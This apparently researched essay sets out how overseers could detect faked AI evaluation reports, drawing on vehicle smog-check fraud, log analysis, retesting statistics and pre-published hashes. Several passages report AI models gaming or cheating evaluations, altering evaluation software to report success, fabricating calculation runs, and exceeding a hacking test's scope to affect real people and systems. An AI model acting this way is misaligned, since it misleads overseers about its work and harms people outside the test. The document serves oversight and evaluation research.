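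- Consecutive readings resembled each other more when the tests were under 5 minutes apart than when they were 15 to 20 minutes apart. Retesting a car that is already connected is quick.
- Newer cars are usually cleaner, but a centre that swaps cars attaches the wrong age to the exhaust. The link between age and emissions was weaker at the centres with the strongest signs of donor cars. The link with air temperature, which a swap can't disturb, was not.

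None of this identifies individual cheaters or shows how many there were. To estimate the number, Oliva built a separate model of how drivers choose between taking an honest test, paying a bribe and missing the deadline. Oliva used the centres with the fewest signs of cheating to estimate how often each kind of car passes honestly, then calculated how much bribery would explain the extra passes elsewhere. By this estimate, at least 9.6% of old-car owners paid a bribe, of about $20. The true figure may be higher, because owners of dirty cars may avoid the honest centres, which would make the estimated honest pass rates too high.

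Most of the centres' customers probably didn't cheat, even though most centres did. An overseer that finds a suspicious pattern in an evaluator's records should not assume that all of the evaluator's work is fake.

### Results on the right side of a limit

Cheating can also change the distribution of results. On 1 April 2003, New York lowered one of its hydrocarbon emissions limits for cars from the 1983 to 1990 model years from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile. Engines don't work differently at exactly 0.8 grams, so with honest testing the number of cars at each emissions level should change smoothly across the limit. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* instead found a sudden drop at the limit.

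Cars with readings between the old and new limits made up 14.5% of first tests in the three months before the change and 5.9% in the three months after. The drop began in the first business hour of 1 April, too early for repairs to explain it. The share of cars with readings above even the old limits hardly changed.

Inspectors could easily fake a clean first result because they could abort a first test twice without reporting it. If they saw a failure coming, they could stop the test, change something and record a later test as the "first".

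Many of the extra passes had very low readings rather than readings just under the new limit, which suggests that inspectors were testing cleaner cars in place of dirty ones and not just warming up engines. In Gujarat, where auditors could write down any number, invented readings clustered just under the limit. People who make up a number seem to choose one that narrowly passes, while people who borrow a clean car have to record whatever it emits. An overseer who looks only for narrow passes will therefore miss many substituted cars.

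For the chatbot that is allowed to help with at most 4 of 200 hacking requests, the equivalent would be many reports with 3 or 4 failures and hardly any with 5 or 6. But an honest evaluator may also report many narrow passes if developers keep fixing their models until they pass. Looking only at first tests reduced this problem in New York. An overseer of AI evaluators would need the first result for every model version, including runs that the evaluator abandoned.

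### Impossible workloads and mismatched cars

Some faking is much easier to see. In January 2023, reporters filmed a small inspection shop in Dallas for 75 minutes and saw no car go in or out. State records showed 23 inspections in that time, according to NBC 5's *Investigators Believe Millions of Texas Cars Were Never Checked for Safety*. On a second visit, they again saw no cars for 75 minutes, while the shop recorded 21 inspections. Another Dallas shop, with a single bay, logged over 89,000 inspections in 2021. At one point it recorded about 450 a day, or one every 80 seconds over a ten-hour day.

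Anyone who had counted the entries would have noticed the problem, but the state had not programmed its database to flag it. An official audit of the first shop's data found 882 fake inspections going back to early or mid-December 2022, yet the shop was still logging inspections in mid-January. The state suspended the shop's licence a day after NBC 5 asked about it. The state could have caught the shop weeks earlier if it had routinely searched the data and acted on what it found.

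Newer cars also send data from their onboard computers, which an overseer can compare with what the inspector typed. If the inspector enters a 2008 pickup and the data come from a 2010 saloon, something is wrong. The EPA said in a 2011 enforcement bulletin that this comparison had made fraud easier to detect than when investigators had to catch inspectors in the act, with undercover cars or surveillance. Its cases include ten convicted inspectors in Nevada, some of whom had issued hundreds of false certificates. In Missouri, the highway patrol found two more inspectors by reviewing its database, and both pleaded guilty.

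Cheaters adapted by plugging in simulators instead of cars. The EPA's bulletin already mentions one in North Carolina, bought on the internet. If a cheater programs the simulator with the right car's details, there may be no mismatch to find, but an inspector might still detect it by testing how it responds to changes. *Fraud detection in an OBD inspection system* (Geilen, Kohn and Tierney, 2014), a patent, describes a method that changes the engine speed, for example, and checks whether an exhaust sensor reacts. A signal that stays flat or keeps repeating suggests tampering. The patent is about altered cars, but the method should also catch crude simulators.

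### What a genuine AI test leaves behind

An AI evaluation produces far more data per test than a car inspection. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by staff of government institutes, METR and others, list the usual contents of a log, which can include the instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, the commands it ran and what they returned, times, error codes and token counts. Developers measure and charge for model use in tokens, which are pieces of text that are on average a bit shorter than an English word. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, would also include the grader's instructions and decisions, because grading can go wrong too.

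Each of these traces could expose a fake, but each can also look strange for innocent reasons.

| Trace | What would look wrong | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Thousands of long attempts finish within minutes | The evaluator ran many attempts at once |
| Token counts | The recorded count doesn't fit the length of the saved text | The count includes reasoning that the developer hides |
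| Developer's usage logs | Too little traffic, or traffic to another version | The evaluator used a second account or a cloud reseller |
| Variety | Ten attempts at a task contain the same long answer, word for word | The harness reused a saved reply to save money |
| Errors | Thousands of attempts without a timeout or failed command | The evaluator deleted broken runs before storing the rest |
| Other jobs | Long passages recur under two models' names | One model is a slightly altered copy of the other |

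A large set of agent transcripts without any errors deserves closer scrutiny, because genuine runs of AI agents are messy. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which tool-use errors occurred in half or more of failed tasks. But Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to filter out incomplete runs before analysing logs, and an honest evaluator may have done that. The overseer should therefore ask for the raw logs as well as the filtered ones.

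Oliva's idea also applies to AI evaluators. An evaluator that saves effort by reusing one model's transcripts for another is doing the equivalent of using a donor car. To check for this, an overseer could compare each transcript with those for the same task in the evaluator's other jobs. Short refusals would be useless here, since many chatbots refuse in nearly the same words. Long agent transcripts are better, because even the same model seldom takes exactly the same path through a difficult task twice. As a baseline, like Oliva's neighbouring lanes, the overseer would also need to know how similar the two models' transcripts are when somebody else tests them.

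Audits of company practices leave much less to search. Repeated text, like that DeepDelver found in the Delve files, may be the best evidence of faking that an overseer can get from the reports alone.

### Accounting for 200 million tokens

The developer's usage logs are probably the most useful of these records, because the evaluator can't edit them. Suppose an evaluator reports that it gave an AI agent 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each, averaging 40,000 tokens per attempt. The total is 500 × 10 × 40,000, or 200 million tokens. The logs should show about that much traffic from the evaluator's account to the model version named in the report, on the test dates.

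A test can use up to a billion tokens without being unusually large. The example in Dubois and colleagues' guide is a hacking test with 40 tasks and 10 runs of each, and each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens.

If the overseer has the transcripts, it can add up their lengths and expect the total to closely match the log. If it knows only the typical length of an attempt, it has to allow for chance variation. Even if the standard deviation of lengths across tasks is as large as the average, and all ten attempts at a task are equally long, the total would usually be within about 9% of 200 million tokens. A log with 190 million tokens is within that range, but one with 20 million is far too low to be explained by chance. The evaluator may have made one attempt at each task and invented the other nine, or it may have sent most of its traffic through another account.

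Too much traffic can be a sign of selective reporting, and traffic to an older version a sign of substitution.

An overseer who compares an evaluator's transcripts with the developer's logs has to count tokens the same way in both. A harness for agents often sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the logs can count the same tokens many times. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The finished transcript has 40,000 tokens, but the developer's computers have processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 40,000, which is 420,000. A complete test of 5,000 attempts would then have 200 million tokens in its transcripts and 2.1 billion in the logs. An evaluator that ran only a tenth of the attempts would show up in the logs as 210 million tokens, which an overseer expecting 200 million could mistake for the complete test.

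Timing gives another check. If the model produces 80 tokens a second, a 40,000-token attempt takes a little over eight minutes. Running 5,000 such attempts would take 29 days one after another, or about 14 hours with 50 running at once. If the timestamps put the whole test inside 20 minutes, more than 2,000 attempts must have been running at once. The developer can say whether the evaluator's account allowed that many.

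Traffic alone shows only that somebody used the model, since an evaluator could send 200 million tokens of junk and invent the results. To check for this, the overseer can pick 50 transcripts at random and ask the developer to confirm that it received those requests and sent those replies. If the evaluator had invented a tenth of its transcripts, a sample of 50 would include at least one fake 99.5% of the time.

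The developer can do this only if it still has the text, and some developers delete it quickly or promise customers not to store it. A developer could instead keep a hash of each exchange, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. If the evaluator ran the model on rented machines, the developer has no logs, and the overseer would have to compare the report with the bill for computing time. None of this helps if the developer is taking part in the fraud.

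### What researchers have found in evaluation logs

Research on evaluation logs has grown quickly since 2025. Most of it is about detecting cheating models and broken tests, with very little on dishonest evaluators, but it still gives an idea of what searching logs can find.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for models that had reached a solution by cheating. Three AI reviewers read each transcript, along with a list of known tricks and information about the intended solution (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of transcripts, depending on the test and the trick, and treats these figures as minimums. The highest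 rate came from a test in which models were supposed to exploit a particular security flaw but sometimes crashed the server instead.

Transcripts can also show which settings an evaluator chose for a test. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that it had been running a well-known programming test with internet access while others ran it without. It learned this from transcripts that other evaluators had posted, because the test's documentation did not specify a setting. An overseer could find lax settings in the same way.

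A model that cheats usually gets a higher score, which makes it look more capable. But a model passes a test for dangerous abilities by scoring low, so the overseer also needs to look for models that scored low for reasons other than a lack of ability. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks, and the transcripts showed that some had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. An evaluator that looked only at the score might have concluded that the agents couldn't hack. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways.

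The test itself may also be broken. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an AI agent handles airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Leaving out the flawed tasks raised the average rate at which 13 models solved the same task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Nobody had faked anything, but the original scores badly understated the models' reliability.

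*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 public transcripts from five benchmarks and found that scoring errors were common enough to matter. It examined only runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures and left the audit of passes to others. This is useful for hacking tests, where a success mistaken for a failure makes a model look safer than it is, but tests that a model passes by doing something correctly require an audit of the passes.

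The closest work to a search for dishonest results is *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026). It introduces Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts and has an AI agent investigate the groups. Stein and colleagues tried it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public ranking of AI agents to which developers submit their own results. The top entry reported a score of 81.8%. In the entry's 364 transcripts, Meerkat found that the developer's software had given the agent instruction files, which on two tasks clearly contained the exact answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of attempts that mentioned these files with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place.

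Stein and colleagues call this cheating by the developer. One of the files reads like a note on an earlier failed attempt, so the transcripts alone may not show whether anyone meant to deceive. The score was inflated either way, and outsiders could discover this only because the ranking's transcripts are public.

Meerkat also did better than AI reviewers that read one transcript at a time, especially when the evidence was spread over several transcripts. Donor transcripts would be evidence of this kind, since the only thing wrong with each may be that another is nearly the same.

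Models can also fabricate results. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched stored replies for claims that a computer had run a calculation, and confirmed ten cases in which the model had invented the run. Evaluators increasingly use AI agents to carry out tests and write up results, so an evaluator could unknowingly publish a fabricated result. An agent under test can also interfere with the record. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that altered the evaluation software to make it report success. The harness should therefore save its logs where the tested agent can't reach them.

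Some evaluators already routinely read their own logs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating by models hasn't inflated the results. This is good practice, but an evaluator that fakes results is unlikely to report what it finds in its own logs.

### Few reports and convincing fakes

Oliva had records for about 20,000 vehicles per centre. An AI evaluator might publish a dozen important reports a year, with perhaps two close to a pass limit. If results near the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, both would be narrow passes a quarter of the time by chance. Searching for bunching is therefore close to useless for AI evaluators at present, and would remain so unless they published far more reports.

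An overseer has much more data to search within a single report. The test with 500 tasks produces 5,000 transcripts, each far longer than a car's test record. The overseer can check these for copied passages, impossible times and an absence of expected errors without needing a second report. But all 5,000 come from one model and one harness, so a single software quirk can affect every one of them. They should count as much less than 5,000 independent pieces of evidence.

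The evaluator may also be able to fake records convincingly. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) prints two tables of results, both of which a language model invented, and asks the reader to choose the real one. It argues that a description of how someone ran an experiment is just as easy to make up. Chatbots can also write transcripts, and a short program can add believable timestamps and error messages.

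Unlike a technician in Mexico City, an AI evaluator can write anything in its own records. Signed logs would reveal later changes, but hashes and signatures don't stop someone from inventing a run, as *MemStrata* (2026), a study of AI memory systems, says of its own safeguards. The study asks outside testers to publish complete records of every request and reply.

Asking for complete transcripts does make faking more work. To fake the example test in full, the evaluator would have to invent 5,000 transcripts of 40,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens. Using a cheaper model to write them would save less than it seems to, and the evaluator would still have to make the commands and their outputs consistent. An evaluator who skips tests out of laziness might decide that running them is easier, but one who wants a particular client to pass would still have a reason to cheat.

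Some details are also hard to invent correctly. If a transcript shows the agent running a command on a file and getting a certain number, the overseer can rerun the command and compare the results. A language model that makes up the output of a long calculation will often get it wrong. A more careful cheat would run the real commands and invent only the tested model's responses, in which case the developer's logs are again the best defence.

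Cheaters also learn what the overseer looks for. Texas fraud investigators described some of their warning signs to NBC 5, which withheld the details of others to avoid helping fraudsters. An overseer of AI evaluators could publish its general method and keep some of the exact checks secret. It would have to disclose those secret checks to any evaluator it accused, so it would need new ones from time to time.

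Finally, an overseer needs records to search, and the Illinois access rules may keep it from getting them. Developers may also object that transcripts contain trade secrets or private data, or that publishing test questions would let future models learn the answers. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. The same arrangement would suit an overseer, which does not need to publish what it reads.

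### How often a flagged report is fake

Suppose an overseer searches 1,000 reports, of which 2% are faked. Its method flags 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the honest reports.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked reports | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest reports | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged reports (27%) are fakes. If the overseer revoked licences because of a flag alone, nearly three out of four revocations would be wrong. This happens because the base rate, the share of all reports that are faked, is low. Honest reports are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fakes do.

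Oliva's test didn't have this problem, because cheating in Mexico City was so common. With 80 centres and a 5% false-alarm rate, at most about 4 of the 63 flagged centres should have been honest. Nobody knows how common cheating is among AI evaluators. If it is as common as it was in Mexico City, a flag is strong evidence, but an overseer can't assume that before investigating.

A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts will flag about 50 in an entirely honest set of 5,000. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, a word search found 26 suspicious replies, only ten of which were fabricated. Independent AI judges assessed all 26, and two experts then read the ten that remained. Checking thousands of replies this way would be unmanageable.

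Counting inspections with warning signs can overstate total fraud. The leader of the Texas investigators told NBC 5 that as many as five million cars a year might have fraudulent inspections, based on the share of inspections with such signs. If even a few per cent of honest inspections show the same signs, the true number could be much lower.

A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the first search looks at the transcripts, and the overseer then compares the 67 flagged reports with the developers' usage logs. If this check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 16 of the 18 fakes and only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest reports. About 87% of the reports flagged by both checks will be fakes, but the checks will have missed four of the original 20. The two checks may not be fully independent, since a harness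 that crashed halfway could cause both strange timestamps and missing traffic.

With 50 reports a year instead of 1,000, the same rates would mean one fake and two or three false alarms. An overseer could easily investigate all of them by hand, so false alarms matter less in a small field, as long as the overseer treats a flag as a reason to ask questions and not as a finding of guilt.

The 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate are invented, and a real overseer would have to measure its own. It could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the search on records of tests its own staff carried out. To estimate the detection rate, it could pay a few skilled people to fabricate reports, tell them how the search works, and count how many reports the search catches.

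## Repeating a sample of tests independently

Searching an evaluator's records can raise a suspicion without settling it, because the evaluator wrote them. A back-check, like the colleges' repeat measurements in Gujarat, gives the overseer independent results to compare with the evaluator's.

An evaluator that fakes convincing transcripts may get past a search of its records, but the fakes won't make a dangerous chatbot behave well when someone else repeats the tests. Repeating tests also doesn't require planting a fault, so nobody has to deceive the evaluator, but the overseer doesn't know the right answer in advance. If the two results differ, either tester may have made a mistake, the system may have changed between tests, or its behavior may vary from one run to the next.

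### California's roadside survey

California repeats smog checks by the side of the road. A highway patrol officer directs randomly chosen cars to an inspection area, where staff of the Bureau of Automotive Repair test them much as a station would. Drivers may refuse, and a failure doesn't affect the car's official status. According to its *Smog Check Executive Summary Report*, the bureau tested about 16,000 cars this way in 2025, while stations carried out 11.3 million first tests, so there was roughly one roadside test for every 700 at a station.

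For its July 2026 report, the bureau looked at petrol cars from model year 2000 onwards that had been smog-checked within the previous year.

| First result at the station | Failed at the roadside, 2022–23 | Failed at the roadside, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 13% of 6,167 | 14% of 25,148 |
| Failed, then certified later | 30% of 345 | 65% of 125 |
| All cars | 14% of 6,512 | 14% of 25,273 |

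Cars that had failed before getting their certificate did much worse than the rest. A 2009 study for the state had found the same pattern and concluded that many of these cars had received either no real repair or one that didn't last.

The bureau says the rate jumped from 30% to 65% because the number of cars was small, but in samples of this size chance would rarely move the rate by more than about 10 points, or somewhat more after the bureau's weighting by model year. Something else probably changed, such as the kind of car surveyed. Only 0.5% of the surveyed cars had first failed their smog check, compared with 6.8% of cars in the whole programme. If the survey had included the same share of these cars as the programme, and 65% of them had failed the survey's test, the overall failure rate would have been about 17% instead of 14%.

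### From a failed retest to an estimate of fraud

Stations failed about 7% of these newer cars in 2024 and 2025, while the roadside tests suggest a true rate of about 15%. On that basis, stations should have failed another 1.5 million cars. The Bureau of Automotive Repair gives several reasons not to blame the stations for all of them:

- By the bureau's account, close to 40% of drivers declined the roadside test, though its counts of 12,000 refusals and 35,000 tests would make it nearer a quarter. Drivers who expected to fail may have been keener to leave, which would make the roadside rate too low.
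- The surveyed cars were two years newer on average than the cars that stations tested. The bureau corrects for this by weighting the results.
- Roadside tests are shorter and leave out some visual and functional checks, so they miss some faults.
- Many owners have their car repaired just before its inspection. In the three months before the due date, the failure rate at stations falls from 10% to 5%. The bureau estimates that 580,000 cars, about 3% of the fleet, would have failed without such repairs.

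A car can also develop a fault in the months between the two tests. The bureau is studying how much this matters and plans to publish the analysis in 2028.

The bureau estimates that fraud is limited to about 5%, after allowing three points for early repairs and two for incomplete self-checks and differences in age, mileage and region. This estimate is what remains of the gap between the two failure rates after subtracting the known causes, not a direct measurement of fraud. The bureau's university reviewers describe the gap as 10 points, which leaves five, but the failure rates of 7% and 15% differ by only eight points, which leaves three. Either remainder would include honest mistakes as well as cheating.

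### Scoring stations by how their cars do next time

The roadside survey tests too few cars to show much about any one station. California has more than 8,000 stations, so 16,000 roadside tests a year come to about two per station. To judge individual stations, the Bureau of Automotive Repair uses a follow-up pass rate, which compares how often a station's cars pass their next inspection with the expected rate.

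Suppose a garage passes 500 cars in 2024. Most of them are due again in 2026, often at another garage. If they fail much more often than similar cars usually do, the first garage probably passed some that it shouldn't have, and its score drops. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the bureau counts 0.9 or above as high performing. The score costs almost nothing to produce because the second inspection would happen anyway.

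Roadside tests support the score, since cars from high-scoring stations failed them less often than cars from low-scoring ones. In the previous edition of the report, roadside failure rates ranged from 13% to 41% depending on the station's score. The rates in the 2026 edition are considerably lower, which the bureau attributes to using each station's score at the time of the car's test instead of at the time the report was written. The new method is a fairer check of whether the score predicts roadside failures, because a later score may already reflect what happened to the same cars.

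Stations that scored below 0.1 handled about 20% of the programme's cars but only 5% of the cars in the roadside survey. The survey therefore seems to have missed many of the worst stations' customers, which is another reason to think that 14% is too low.

The score takes about two years to arrive, and a false pass at the first garage stays hidden if the next garage is lenient too. The bureau's quality mark, STAR, is a poor guide to the score. STAR stations averaged 0.479 and the others 0.477, a difference that the reviewers called very small.

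### Honest retests that disagree

A retest can give a different result even if everyone is honest and nothing has changed. Wenzel (2001) noted that a single car's emissions can vary so much that some failing cars may pass a second test without repair. In *Short-term emissions deterioration in the California and Phoenix I/M programs*, Wenzel, Singer and colleagues (2004) studied cars that came back early for their next inspection, often because the owner was selling.

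In California, 20% of the cars that had failed and then passed failed another test within three months, compared with 5% of those that had passed at the first attempt. The rates were even higher in Phoenix, which had a centralised programme instead of competing private garages. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that the likely cause was variable emissions rather than fraud by garages. According to their model, up to 74% of the Phoenix cars that failed at first passed the retest because their emissions varied, not because anyone had fixed them.

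For example, a car might exceed the limit on half of its tests. If its owner brings it back unrepaired after a fail, it has an even chance of passing, and then an even chance of failing the next inspection. An overseer who sees a fail, a pass and another fail may suspect the garage that passed it, although every reading was correct.

These figures come from tests that measured exhaust directly, and the fault codes stored by newer cars probably vary less. The comparison with Phoenix is still a good model for other overseers, because to judge how much disagreement is suspicious, they need to know how much testers disagree when they have no reason to cheat.

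### Why an AI model's results vary

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, usually picking each token partly at random from several likely ones, so it may refuse a request once and help with the same request the next time. An evaluator can often reduce this randomness but can seldom eliminate it, because tiny rounding differences in the developer's computers can still change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. For an agent, one different command early on can lead to a completely different attempt.

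The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. If those runs are typical, a retest of five runs would have about a 31% chance of missing this behaviour. A retest would need 13 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

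The result also depends on the test setup. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice for hacking tests at the time but no longer is. A back-checker using AISI's newer setup could test the same model and find nothing, because the model could not reach a real system.

Undocumented settings and faulty tasks, such as those that CAISI and Kirgis and colleagues found, can make scores differ too. A developer may also have updated the model, its hidden instructions or its filters since the first test. An overseer has to rule out all of these causes before it treats a different score as evidence against the evaluator.

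### When a difference is too large for chance

Suppose an evaluator reports 3 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts. A back-checker sends the same requests to the same version with the same settings, and gets 14. The usual way to compare two such rates is to divide the difference between them by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub>) )

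Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of attempts, and p is the rate for both tests together, which is 17 in 2,000, or 0.85%. The two rates differ by 1.1 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.41 points, so z is about 2.7. If both tests were run honestly and in the same way, a gap this large in either direction would appear less than 1% of the time.

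If the back-checker had found 8 harmful answers instead of 14, z would be about 1.5. Results from honestly run tests would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time, so the overseer would have little reason to accuse anyone.

The formula is a bit rough when the counts are this small, but an exact check is easy. If the tests were the same, each of the 17 harmful answers was equally likely to turn up in either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 and 14 would then be about 1.3%. For a split of 3 and 8, it would be 23%.

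A gap of 3 against 14 is a good reason to investigate, but about one in 100 honest evaluations would produce one like it. Smaller gaps become convincing if they recur in the same direction across jobs. Five jobs that each came out at 3 against 8 would add up to 15 against 40 in 5,000 attempts, which gives a z of about 3.4. However, a back-checker with a stricter grader would also find more harm every time. To rule this out, the overseer can have the same grader read both sets of replies.

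The earlier chatbot test, with 3 harmful replies to 200 requests and a limit of 4, is too small for back-checking to work well. A back-checker who found 5 harmful replies would have reversed the verdict but learned almost nothing about the evaluator. They would have to find at least 12 for the difference between the two counts to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Overseers should therefore compare the counts as well as the verdicts.

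The calculation also assumes that both testers used the same requests. If the second tester used new ones, the results can differ more than the formula predicts. For example, if the 1,000 attempts were 100 requests sent ten times each, 14 harmful answers might come from just two requests that the first evaluator never thought of.

### How much of the test to repeat

A back-checker doesn't have to start from scratch, and different kinds of repeat find different faults.

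| What the back-checker does | What it can expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grades the saved replies again | A careless or lenient grader | Invented replies, or replies from another version |
| Sends the same requests to the same version | Fabrication, substitution, and reporting only the best of several runs | Requests that were too easy |
| Writes new requests about the same danger | Requests that were too easy, or that the developer had trained the model to refuse | Whether the original numbers were honest, since new requests can give a different score |

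Regrading saved replies takes few resources and needs no access to the model, so an overseer could do it for every important report. Sending the same requests to the model again is the closest equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks and the best defence against invented results.

A back-checker can also save money by repeating only part of a test. The agent test with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each uses 200 million tokens, but repeating 50 randomly chosen tasks would use only 20 million. Results on a single task can also expose a discrepancy. If an evaluator reports that an agent failed a task in all ten attempts, and the back-checker sees it succeed in eight out of ten, the chance of such a large difference between identical tests is below one in 1,000. Vehicle inspectors can't make this kind of comparison because they seldom measure the same car ten times.

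### What has to survive until the retest

To repeat the chatbot test exactly, a back-checker needs the same model version with its hidden instructions and filters. It also needs the 200 requests, the harness, the settings for randomness and reply length, and the grader with its instructions. If the grader is an AI model, its maker may retire it. To repeat a test of an agent, the back-checker also needs a copy of the machine the agent worked on. If the agent used the live internet, an exact repeat is impossible because websites change.

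Stored transcripts remain useful after a model is no longer available, as Anthropic found when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

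The second review corrected the first only because the January transcripts still existed. It also helped that Anthropic had to assemble its files for an outsider.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. A back-checker that borrowed this partner's harness could have repeated the mistake and reported that the results agreed. An overseer that can afford it should therefore have at least some tests rebuilt from the written description.

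The developer and the evaluator should each keep part of what is needed to repeat the tests. Developers won't hand out copies of their most valuable models, so the developer would have to store the tested version and run it when the overseer asks. The evaluator should keep the requests, which have to stay secret from the developer. On the day of the report, both could give the overseer hashes of their files. Proving that the stored version is the one the evaluator tested is a separate technical problem.

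The retention rules in California's law and the federal bill cover documents and supporting materials, but a retest also needs a working model. A developer might reasonably object to keeping every old version available for years. Soon after the reports come in, the overseer could randomly choose which tests to repeat, and let the developer retire versions not needed for those tests after perhaps three months. Retesting soon would also leave less time for the model's instructions and filters to change.

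### Private evidence and outside judgement

To repeat an audit of company practices, a second auditor has to examine the same evidence and see whether it supports the same judgement, because there are no requests to resend. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models pose little danger, and METR's reviews of those reports give an idea of how much depends on access. These reviews weren't strictly back-checks, because METR was reviewing a developer's claims and not another evaluator's work.

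For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough, not because of its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful auditor who saw only the public version could have thought better of the monitoring.

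More evidence can also change a judgement in the developer's favour. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating research. It would probably have disagreed with the company based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed after considering later evidence, including its own tests.

METR saw a private version of the corresponding section of the August report, along with a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

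An outside expert can't check much of METR's reasoning from the published version of its related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic did let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, which is far better than silent deletion. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a second reviewer with full access might have disagreed in good faith.

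An overseer may not be able to verify such judgements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A back-checker can test a claim that a model gave 3 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, but has no comparable procedure for testing a claim that risk is low. The overseer can ask an auditor to break such a claim into parts, some of which a second person could check, such as how many of 100 known incidents the company's monitoring caught.

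Even then, the second person needs access to the company's systems. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. This access is unusually deep, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and to one evaluator. An overseer that wanted someone else to repeat METR's work would have to ask Anthropic to give another team access, and Anthropic could refuse unless a law or contract provided for it.

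## Technical proof that a test was run

Technicians in Mexico City could not type in false exhaust readings. Oliva showed that they instead produced false certificates by recording a clean car's genuine readings under a dirty car's details.

The same thing could happen in an AI test. A tamper-proof recording of 200 refusals is no evidence about a model if a different model produced them. A proof therefore has to link the model, the tests, the run and the report, because someone can cheat if any one of those links is weak.

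### Hashes published before the test

The simplest way to show that the model and the tests weren't changed is to publish their hashes in advance. Before testing the chatbot, the evaluator puts its 200 requests, the harness, the grader's instructions and the pass limit of 4 into one file and publishes the file's hash, a code of perhaps 64 characters. The developer does the same for the model version with its hidden instructions and filters. Nobody can work out the requests from the hash, so they stay secret. After the test, the overseer gets the files, computes the hashes again and compares them with the published ones. If the evaluator raised the limit to 6 after counting 5 harmful replies, the hashes won't match.

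A hash can reveal content that is short or predictable. The evaluator's result is a whole number from 0 to 200, so if it published a hash of that result, anyone could hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

The evaluator could also publish hashes for ten different sets of requests and later reveal only the set that gave the best result. The chatbot that helps with 3% of hacking requests would pass at least one of the ten sets about 96% of the time. The overseer therefore needs to know about every hash, which is easier if they are all published in one place.

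*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies these techniques to public agencies that use AI to score research proposals. The agency would sign and publish the hashes of its approved model and scoring rules when it adopts them. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

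### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

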